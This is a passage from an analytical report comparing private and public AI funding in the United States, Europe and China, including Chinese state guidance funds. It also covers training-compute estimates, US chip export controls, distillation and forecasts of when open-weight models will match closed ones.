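By a rough estimate, 90% of the private money in the table's 2026 rounds went to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose main models are closed, and the rest went to DeepSeek and Moonshot, which release open-weight models. The first three companies are American and the other two are Chinese, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of openness from that of country. An American exception is Thinking Machines, which raised $2 billion in 2025 and has since released open-weight models.

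Sorting by company also assumes that each company spends its money on one kind of model, but OpenAI paid for its open-weight gpt-oss models out of the same funds as its closed ones. Several of the most important open-weight families have no funding rounds because they belong to large listed companies. Alibaba pays for Qwen, Google for Gemma and Amazon for Ergo, and the figures for private investment include none of those budgets.

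## Public funding and Chinese state investment funds

Governments fund AI through research grants, purchases of systems for their own use and, in China, investments in companies. Stanford HAI estimates that US federal agencies awarded about $20.4 billion for AI between 2013 and 2024. The most widely quoted figure for China is $184 billion, which *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced from state investment funds to AI companies. The two figures are not directly comparable because the American one covers grants and purchases, while the Chinese one covers investments that are expected to earn a return.

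### How the AI Index finds public spending

Government budgets often include AI in broader science or technology programmes, so Stanford HAI looks for it in individual awards instead. The appendix to the 2025 edition, where Stanford HAI explains the search, describes three steps:

1. Collect public records of awards. The American records come from a federal spending database. Most of the European ones come from Tenders Electronic Daily, where EU law requires governments to publish contracts above certain values.
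2. Translate the descriptions into English and search them for a long list of AI terms.
3. Use language-processing models to estimate how likely each match is to concern AI. People check the matches that score below 20%, as well as all high-value contracts.

For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI changed how it totals American contracts and grants. It now counts only money that agencies committed after AI first appeared in an award. If a contract added AI work in its eighth year, for example, the first seven years of funding are no longer counted. This change probably explains most of the drop in the American total for 2013 to 2023, from about $25 billion in the 2025 edition to $14.6 billion in the 2026 edition. Britain's total for the same years rose from $568 million to about $1.1 billion.

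This kind of search misses any award whose description doesn't mention AI, such as a contract for a general-purpose supercomputer that researchers later use to train models. In the 2025 edition, more than a quarter of the matching contracts had no dollar value listed. Public databases also leave out classified contracts. The US Government Accountability Office found that 49 agencies had not reported to the federal database.

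Governments can also help AI companies without awarding a contract or grant, through tax relief, cheap loans, land or electricity. For example, a 2025 executive order directed three US departments to offer federal sites to private data-centre builders and to speed up permits. The AI Index total does not include such help, though it may be worth a lot to a company.

### American and European totals

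The American total combines three kinds of awards, including "other transaction agreements," which let an agency avoid many of the usual purchasing rules.

| Type of award | Number, 2013–24 | Total, 2013–24 | Median award | Total, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 22,364 | $15.9 billion | $304,000 | $5.05 billion |
| Contracts | 3,347 | $3.9 billion | $150,000 | $0.69 billion |
| Other transaction agreements | 185 | $0.65 billion | $1 million | $0.12 billion |

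The Department of Defense accounted for 73% of the contracts and other transaction agreements by value, but only about 12% of the 2024 total when grants are included. Most of the money went out as grants, and the health department and the National Science Foundation provided 79% of grant money that year. The median grant was $304,000, so most grants must have paid for ordinary research projects rather than for training large language models.

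*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a rival count by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), covers federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. The latest batch has 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion, about 8% of the contracts' potential value of $91.8 billion, which is what the government would pay if it used every option and placed every possible order.

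Denford and colleagues also report that the Defense Department has 98.9% of federal AI spending, measured by the potential value of contracts. A few very large military contracts could account for most of that share, even if the department never places most of the orders.

European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The United Kingdom accounted for $1.6 billion, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. Defence made up less than 1% of the European contracts in 2023, compared with 75% of the American ones.

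The European figure leaves out grants, because Stanford HAI could not collect them systematically. If European governments awarded grants in the same proportion to contracts as the United States, their total would be about $16 billion. European records also tend to give the maximum value of a long-term agreement instead of the payments under it. In 2024, Europe's contracts came to $1.25 billion and America's, including other transaction agreements, came to $0.81 billion, but Europe did not necessarily spend more, because the records differ. The 2025 edition warned against using these data to compare countries.

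### Public and private money over the same years

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a web summary of the AI Index chapter, calls American public investment modest compared with private spending, citing $20.4 billion of public money and $285.9 billion of private investment. But the public figure covers twelve years, while the private one covers only 2025.

A fairer comparison uses the $471.4 billion that American companies raised from 2013 to 2024.

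| Years compared | Private investment | Public awards | Private divided by public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private 2025, public 2013–24 (as published) | $285.9 billion | $20.4 billion | 14 |
| 2013–24 for both | $471.4 billion | $20.4 billion | 23 |
| 2024 for both | $109.9 billion | $5.9 billion | 19 |

Private investment was therefore 23 times public spending over the same period. (American private investment in 2025 was also 23 times China's, but this is a coincidence.) The published comparison overstates the importance of public money. If public spending stayed at its 2024 level in 2025, private investment that year was almost 50 times as large.

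The ratio compares different kinds of payment. Private investment buys a share of a company, while public grants pay for research and public contracts pay for products. A company that wins a government contract would record the money as a sale. If we count only grants as public investment, the ratio rises from 23 to 30. The public total is also incomplete, for the reasons above. If the true total were twice as high, private investment would still be about 12 times as large.

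### How Chinese guidance funds work

A government guidance fund is an investment fund that a Chinese ministry, province or city sets up to earn a return while supporting industries it wants to develop. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) explains how these funds work. The government sponsor sets a fundraising target, pays part of it from its budget and seeks the rest from other investors. A manager chooses the investments, and the investors share the gains or losses. To attract other investors, the sponsor may offer to give up its own interest payments or cover their losses.

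Most funds aim to raise 70 to 80% of their money from these other investors, which Chinese officials call "social capital". Many of them are state-owned companies and banks, although the term suggests private money. In the first phase of the national chip fund, the finance ministry held 26%, an arm of the China Development Bank 23% and the state tobacco company 14%. Luong and colleagues quote a commentator who found no private money in that phase.

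Beraja and colleagues write that the government sponsor usually supplies most of a fund's capital, but Luong and colleagues' description implies that it supplies 20 to 30%. In both accounts, state-owned investors supply much of the rest.

Guangzhou launched a 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) AI fund in April 2026. According to Macao News' *Guangzhou launches 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader*, the city and its districts will pay at most 40%, so at least 12 billion yuan has to come from others. The fund must also earn at least 4% a year. State-owned companies in Guangzhou already ran nearly 200 funds, totaling over 160 billion yuan, that included AI among their priorities.

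Guidance funds often invest in other funds, which then choose companies or pass the money on to more funds. Beraja and colleagues found that 73% of the money took an indirect route.

### Where the $184 billion comes from

Beraja and colleagues combined two commercial investment databases with China's company register, which lists shareholders, to find out which companies received the money. They identified 1,863 government funds and followed their investments through up to four layers, stopping whenever they reached a company that made products or provided services. They traced more than 90% of the money this way.

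They then searched the business descriptions in the register for AI terms. The list included specific terms, such as "machine learning" and "facial recognition", and broader ones, such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million companies matched, and state funds had invested $184 billion in 9,623 of them. A maker of factory equipment could match on "automation" alone. The total therefore covers far more than AI model development, and probably more than the AI Index's private investment figures do.

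Stanford HAI reports that guidance funds "deployed" $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023. Beraja and colleagues use this number once for the amount the funds had invested over a decade and once for their total capital. Their other figures suggest that less than $912 billion reached companies. AI companies received $184 billion, or 23% of the invested money, which implies a total of $800 billion. The remaining $112 billion may be money the funds had not invested, or investments the researchers couldn't trace to a company.

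The total capital of China's government guidance funds is uncertain. The East is Read's *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China* gives two estimates for June 2019. The data company Zero2IPO counted 4 trillion yuan in 1,686 funds, while ChinaVenture counted 2 trillion yuan in 1,311.

### Unraised, idle and wasted money

Guidance funds can raise far less than the targets governments announce for them. By early 2020, the funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan ($672 billion), or 43% of their combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion), according to Luong and colleagues.

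Some of the money that funds raise sits idle. China's National Audit Office checked a sample of provincial venture capital guidance funds in 2018 and found that one in six had never made an outside investment. One reason is that local governments often require funds to invest nearby. Many regions set up AI funds despite having few AI companies, so some managers invested in businesses that barely qualified.

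Other funds used the money for purposes that had little to do with new technology. Auditors in Shandong province found that guidance funds had put nearly 2 billion yuan ($300 million) into loans, asset management products and similar uses. Funds also tended to avoid young companies, although many were meant to support them. In 2018, only about a quarter of their investments went to companies at the seed or start-up stage.

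Luong and colleagues drew on hundreds of Chinese documents, mostly from 2014 to 2020. Audits and press reports are good evidence that waste occurred, but they focus on problems, so they do not show what share of their money the funds wasted. Luong and colleagues conclude that guidance funds are probably better than the direct subsidies they replaced, and that some well-run funds succeed.

Beraja and colleagues found more encouraging results when they counted the AI software products companies made. Companies with state investment had increased their output by about 500% by the end of 2023, growing faster than companies with private investment. But private funds had picked companies that were already making three times as much software, and those companies still had the higher total in 2023. Growing quickly is easier from a small base, and a count of products does not measure their quality.

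Of the AI companies that received both state and private investment, 71% got the state investment first. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government's choice of a company reassures private investors, especially when the company has achieved little yet. But a 2014 study that Luong and colleagues cite found that guidance funds pushed private investors out in places with well-developed venture capital markets. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, concludes that it remains unclear whether the returns justify such large investments.

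Some state money has also replaced foreign money. According to Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, as tensions with the United States grew. By July 2026, the state was the largest venture capital investor in Chinese technology, according to Chen (2026) in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*.

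Wang adds that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed in two years, and that many investors in China see this as a sign of a bubble. Wang thinks it more likely that industrial policy is working as it did for solar panels and electric cars, industries that state money also helped build.

### Adding state money to the comparison

The $184 billion is about one and a half times the $119.4 billion of private investment that the AI Index records for China between 2013 and 2024. In the United States, public awards equal about 4% of private investment. Counting public money as well as private investment narrows the gap between the countries considerably.

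| | Private, 2013–24 | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $471.4 billion | $20.4 billion (2013–24) | $491.8 billion |
| China | $119.4 billion | $184 billion (2000–2023) | $303.4 billion |
| US total divided by China's | 3.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

The figures start in different years, but this probably causes only a small error because guidance funds invested little in AI before about 2015. The Chinese figure also leaves out 2024 and possibly part of 2023.

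Double counting could matter more, because when a state fund and private investors invest in the same round, as they did for DeepSeek in June 2026, a database of private deals may record the whole amount. Beraja and colleagues found that 4,115 of the 9,623 AI companies had both state and private investors, and that these companies made up 52% of the state funds' portfolio. If the private figures already included all the state money in those companies, China's total would fall to about $208 billion and the ratio would rise to 2.4.

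The broad definition of an AI company also makes China's total too high, while leaving out state spending on AI outside guidance funds makes it too low. Beraja and colleagues put government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year and cite an estimate of up to $10 billion for AI research in 2018. The ratio of 1.6 is therefore rough, but state money clearly makes up a much larger share of the total in China than in the United States.

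Public funding can't close the much wider gap in private investment that opened in 2025. If guidance funds invested the $184 billion over about ten years, they put an average of $18 billion a year into AI companies. At that rate, adding public money for both countries would reduce the 2025 ratio of US to Chinese investment from 23 to between nine and ten.

### Loans and state-owned companies

China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) lists four main sources of money for AI and related technology in China: large companies, the government budget, bank loans, and equity markets together with state-backed funds. The large companies expected to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. They include the three big telecoms operators, which the state owns, so public and corporate money are hard to separate here too.

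The state also owns most of China's large banks. By the end of 2025, small and medium-sized technology companies owed banks 3.63 trillion yuan (over $500 billion), according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation*. These loans cover every kind of technology, and the companies have to repay them, so the public contribution is only what state support saves the borrower. For example, if state support lowers the interest rate on a $100 million loan by two percentage points, it is worth $2 million a year.

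### What governments have promised since

The table lists some newer commitments. All the amounts are promises or targets, and none of them measures what anyone has spent.

| Programme | Announced amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China's national venture capital guidance fund | 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) | Announced in March 2025, since launched |
| China's AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Set up in January 2025 |
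| Guangzhou's AI fund | 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) | Launched in April 2026 |
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion | Announced in February 2025 |

Headlines usually mention the national venture capital fund, often giving its size as $138 billion, the value of 1 trillion yuan when officials announced it. GZERO Media's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* says the money is to come from local governments and private firms over 20 years. That is about $7 billion a year for all advanced technology. If AI companies received 23% of it, as they did from earlier guidance funds, they would get around $1.6 billion a year. In February 2026, Xinhua still described the 1 trillion yuan as an estimate of the fund's total size.

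The smaller AI Industry Investment Fund may matter more to young AI companies. McKay reports in *Inside China's State-Backed $8.2 Billion AI Investment Strategy* that it concentrates on early-stage projects. Guangzhou's fund will begin with three sub-funds of 0.5 to 3 billion yuan each, so its first phase will use less than half of the announced 20 billion yuan.

The EU's gigafactories are planned data centres for training very large models. The European Commission wants public and private investors to share the cost, so only part of the €20 billion would be public money. The $500 billion Stargate project in the United States is a private venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, though it is often mistaken for a government programme because its backers announced it at the White House.

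Governments have built many smaller computing centres. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's data, counts 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia (up from three in 2018), and 41 in North America. EuroHPC, a joint EU programme, led much of the growth in Europe and Central Asia. The National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing power, contributed to the growth in North America. The counts don't reflect the machines' size, and private companies own most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity.

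### Publicly funded open models

Public money has paid for some of the few models that meet the stricter standard of open-source AI. In August 2025, the NSF announced $75 million for a project to build open models for scientific research, and Nvidia added $77 million. The project is led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit that makes OLMo. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded Ai2 at its start, so OLMo is only partly a public project.

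Switzerland's Apertus is closer to a fully public model. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, one-fortieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The developers trained it on Alps, a supercomputer that Switzerland had already paid for, so a search for AI contracts would miss much of what Apertus cost the public.

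These projects have very small budgets by commercial standards. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round was about 1,600 times as large as the NSF's contribution to Ai2. A university can use OLMo or Apertus to study how training data affects a model, which it can't do with Kimi or Claude. But budgets of this size can't pay for a frontier model.

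## Why the gap moves, and forecasts of it

AI developers spend much of the money they raise on computing power, and a shortage of chips is the usual explanation for why Chinese models trail American ones. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps developers that are behind catch up. Commercial incentives also affect the gap between open-weight and proprietary models, because a strong model is open-weight only if its owner decides to publish its weights.

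### How much computing power the models took

As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token. Epoch AI estimates that its successor, K2.5, was trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would be enough for about 30 trillion tokens if K2.5 also uses 32 billion parameters per token. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size or how much data it was trained on, and Epoch AI labels its estimate for that model "speculative".

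| Model | Released | Training operations | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |
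| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

On these figures, GPT-5 took about 11 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5. But computing power predicts the scores poorly. Grok 4, from xAI, took 86 times as many operations as K2.5 and scored slightly lower. GPT-4 took almost four times as many as K2.5 and scored 22 points lower, because developers learned to get far more out of each operation in the three years between the two models.

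The training compute estimate for gpt-oss-120b helps separate the effect of releasing a model's weights from the effect of the developer's country. OpenAI could buy Nvidia's best chips, yet it used about as much computing power to train this model as Chinese developers used for theirs. A small training run therefore does not prove that a developer was short of chips. A developer may also keep an open-weight model small so that other people can afford to run it.

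K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. If better methods alone had made up for the difference in computing power, training would have become 11 times as efficient in that time, which would be remarkably fast. The estimate of the computing power used to train GPT-5 may be too high, or OpenAI may have used its chips less efficiently than it could have. K2.5 may also have been trained on other models' answers.

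### Better methods or more chips?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

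This disclosure makes computing power look less important, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers have enough of it. A model just below Anthropic's limit could still have used 17 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it to find better methods.

Kaplan's other evidence concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but on Anthropic's version of the ECI, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a better (lower) loss of 0.876 but scores 137, which is below o1.

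Kaplan attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A developer that can't afford a bigger pretraining run can still gain a great deal at this stage, as DeepSeek did with R1, released 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview.

Better methods also spread. Chinese developers build on each other's published work, and Lambert thinks this gives them an advantage over American companies, where researchers trade secrets informally. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company could not simply add computing power and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot reports a gain of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency from Kimi K2 to K3 and credits two changes to the model's architecture.

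K3 was also nearly three times as large as K2. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi attributes many of K3's gains to its size and notes that a preliminary ECI score put it exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. That is some evidence against a sudden breakthrough in methods.

Lambert was surprised that the Americans' much larger budgets had not produced a wider gap, and suggests that the relationship between computing power and performance may explain why. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power is always the same number of points behind, however much the two have. The gap widens only if the rival's computing power grows by a larger factor than the developer's.

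### Chip controls and rented data centres

The United States has tried to widen that ratio. Since 2022, exporters have needed a licence to ship Nvidia's H100 chips to China. Chinese developers responded partly by renting the chips in other countries. Forbes Ukraine's *Китайські Alibaba та ByteDance тренують ШІ-моделі за кордоном, щоб отримати чипи Nvidia*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models in Southeast Asia. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the ban, trained in China instead.

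Renting computing time on advanced chips appeared to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule banned exports of these chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" based in China, but the rule did not mention rentals. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which wrote the rule, now says that it always covered them.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 explicitly covers them. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing controls. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres count as one, and the rule can apply to chips already installed.

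The limit is roughly equal to 750 H100s, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, 750 of them would need over seven months for a run the size of Kimi K2.5's. A Chinese developer that stayed below the limit could fine-tune a model but could hardly train a new flagship in a reasonable time.

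The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. Some operators that already rent chips to Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to get permission, and BIS will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

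Moonshot depends heavily on chips it rents abroad. It normally leaves about six months between major releases, and a person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. In that case, Kimi K4 might not arrive until around mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, and The Information reported that it had dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

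Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but released the smaller GLM-5.4 instead. The new rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and a developer that is behind schedule has a reason to blame American policy.

### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

A Chinese developer that can't rent Nvidia chips can try to train on domestic ones. DeepSeek tried this in 2025 but failed and had to delay a model, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek has kept working with Huawei since then, and so has Z.ai.

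Huawei's next generation of chips will still be much slower than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. The Nvidia chip also has twice as much memory and reads it about five times as fast. Huawei can partly compensate by using more chips, but its systems then have to run reliably for weeks or months.

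Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether they can. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the gap to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to American controls.

Any effect of the November rule will take time to appear in the lag, because developers use computing power months before they release a model. For the same reason, Epoch AI compared each period's research spending at Z.ai and MiniMax with the cost of training runs for models released a quarter later. Models released in December 2026 will therefore provide little evidence of the rule's effect.

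### What distillation contributes

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it large numbers of prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer then doesn't have to pay people to write the examples. The most useful answers include the closed model's reasoning, because they also show how to reach the result. American companies now hide much of that reasoning.

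In September 2026, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI reported stopping an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from architectural changes, not distillation. This explanation of the gains doesn't rule out some use of distillation.

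Other evidence suggests that the practice is common. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* mentions a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job adverts. The review concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models. A source also told Reuters that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use.

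American developers also use Chinese models to train their own. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its open-weight model Inkling, according to Fortune. Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights, so it couldn't have cut off access as Anthropic can with Claude.

None of this shows how much of the gap distillation closes. The policy researcher Miles Brundage said in May 2026 that he had seen no good analysis of the question, and the later evidence consists of judgements and anonymous reports. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without a rival model's answers, and compare the results on private benchmarks. No such test of a leading Chinese model appears to be public.

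If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 200 million exchanges would total 400 billion tokens. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, so the distilled text would be a small addition to the pretraining data but a very large set of examples for the later stages of training. This agrees with Chan's view that measures against distillation mostly affect updates between flagship models, while limits on computing power affect the flagships themselves.

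It also fits thezvi's assessment that K3's later training is closer to the frontier than its pretraining. thezvi thinks distillation from Claude is clearly part of the explanation but "nothing close to the whole story". Lambert wrote in February that distillation probably accounted for much of open models' ability to keep up, but that it was becoming less relevant. In reinforcement learning, a model improves through its own attempts at a task, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts.

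The delay to GLM-5.5 is the best evidence that distillation still matters. One of Reuters' sources said better safeguards at American companies were part of the reason the model was late. The chip rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published its report, so it can't explain much of the delay. But the safeguards had evidently not yet held back the best open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched a month after Anthropic's announcement. Its lag when the weights came out was the shortest of the major releases Raschka lists.

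Anthropic is not a neutral source, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to keep their lead in AI "as large as possible". Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. People in Washington told Qian that the United States should extend its lead through export controls and stricter measures against distillation. Nobody Qian asked could say how large a lead would be enough.

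### Why followers publish and leaders don't

A developer with the best model can charge a high price for it, but would lose much of that income if other companies could host the same weights. A developer in fifth place has less to lose, and publishing its weights brings it users and free improvements from outside researchers. Foreign customers who would never send their data to a server in China can run the model themselves. Publishing the weights also attracts investors. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls the impression of keeping up with the frontier crucial to Chinese developers' fundraising.

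Releasing open models also suits companies that earn their money from other products. Amazon rents out computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so both gain when customers run more models, whoever made them. Amazon charges a tenth as much for Ergo as the closed models ahead of it cost, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, agrees that open models can increase use of a company's cloud and hardware, but considers lasting revenue from them uncertain, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*.

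OpenAI, which has a lead to protect, released an open-weight model well behind its best. The model, gpt-oss-120b, came out two days before GPT-5. On the ECI, it scores nine points below GPT-5 and level with GPT-5 nano, the smallest and cheapest version. OpenAI could therefore compete with Chinese open models without giving away anything its main customers were paying for.

Successful followers have a financial incentive to move to closed models, because customers pay much more per token for them. Income per token is also falling. UA.News reports that paid traffic on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026 while spending grew 7.6-fold, so the average price per token fell by 83%.

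Alibaba began withholding the weights of its largest models in 2025. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* noted that Qwen3-Max was not open-weight, although Alibaba published good Qwen models at nearly every smaller size. Alibaba's larger Qwen 4 model is also available only through an API. Moonshot still publishes its best models, but under stricter licences than before.

Meta's move away from open weights had the largest effect on the measured gap. Meta had led open-weight development, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model. Epoch AI gives Muse Spark 155.1 points, a level that closed models had first reached 62 days earlier. If Meta had published the weights, open models would have been two months behind on the day of its release. Instead, the best open-weight model that Epoch AI scored that month, Kimi K2.6, was five months behind. A decision about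 how to release one model can therefore change the measured lag by three months, even if developers' capabilities stay the same.

Some developers still have reasons to keep their models open. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 in the spring, below the open K2.6 at 151.6, and a company gains little by withholding a model when customers can download a better one. Chinese state investment may also let some developers keep releasing open models longer than their revenue would allow. If that support ended and the strongest Chinese models became closed, the open-weight lag would grow even if the gap between the countries did not.

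### A straight line to December 3, 2026

The most precise forecast of parity is in *Prediction*, by Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword. It tracks how many months the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024. A straight line fitted to the lag and extended about six months ahead reached zero around December 3, 2026.

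On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a different index. The forecast was also wrong on the Intelligence Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points by late November and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47.

A straight-line forecast assumes that whatever reduced the lag will continue at the same rate. Extended further, the line would have put open models ahead of closed ones by Christmas. The lag rises and falls with each release, so the slope also depends on where the data begins and ends. Part of the decline may come from applying the index's newer tests to older models.

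Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously and tested it in the same post by repeating the calculation on 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The average lag was just under five months, with almost no trend. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags had grown moderately. A flat trend was the better forecast, since it matches the average daily lag between the releases of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

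In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis found a different trend. They divided the history of language models into three eras, chose benchmarks to suit each, and timed how long open models took to match each era's first leading closed model.

| Era | Closed model to match | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
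| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The first figure follows from the finding that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era. That finding rests on three cases, and the result for the third depends on which proprietary model is used. GPT-5.2 came out a few weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it. If GPT-5.2 is used, the time falls from 8.5 months to six, which is a drop of less than a third rather than a half.

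Open models can take less time to match an era's first model without getting closer to the frontier. By the time K2.6 had caught up with Opus 4.5, closed developers had released several better models. Cloutier and colleagues expect the gap to reopen whenever a closed developer starts a new era. They preferred Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work even though Kimi K3 beat it on their combined score.

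### Lambert's bets

In February 2026, Lambert thought the most likely outcome by far was that the best open models would stay six to nine months behind. By the middle of the year, Interconnects forecast that American closed developers would clearly pull ahead, although open models would keep up on established benchmarks.

The main technical argument that the gap will grow is that companies with many users have better information for training. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that resemble real work, and companies whose agents millions of people use can see which tasks matter and where the agents fail. They might also train directly on users' reactions. An open-weight developer learns much less from its models' use, because most of it happens on other companies' servers. If this is right, the gap should grow first in long, varied office work and remain small in programming, where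 public code and automatic tests provide plenty of training material.

The results so far are mixed. Kimi K3 came second on a private test of office documents in July, which counts against Lambert's argument, but open-weight models did badly on Epoch AI's own work in October. Consistently short lags on new private tests of this kind would be strong evidence against the argument.

Lambert also expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding difficulties before others, possibly by the end of 2026, and to release weaker models three to nine months later. The best-known ones, DeepSeek and Moonshot, have not had these difficulties, and both raised billions of dollars in 2026. The prediction could still prove right if investors lose patience, but the slowdown reported in November has other causes.

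Lambert also bet that changes in distillation would not determine the balance between open and closed models. That bet will have been wrong if Z.ai and Moonshot fall well behind mainly because they can no longer use American models' answers. The cause will be hard to establish, because the chip rule began to affect the same companies at almost the same time.

Two further predictions concern the use of open models. Lambert expected them to take a growing share of repetitive, automated work, which is consistent with their rise on OpenRouter. The second prediction is that American open models will slowly regain ground in adoption from early 2027. Early signs include Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron, and Amazon has since added another American open model, Ergo. Downloads and derivative models during 2027 will test the second prediction, and a continued rise in the share of derivatives built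 on Qwen would count against it.

### The nine-month estimate

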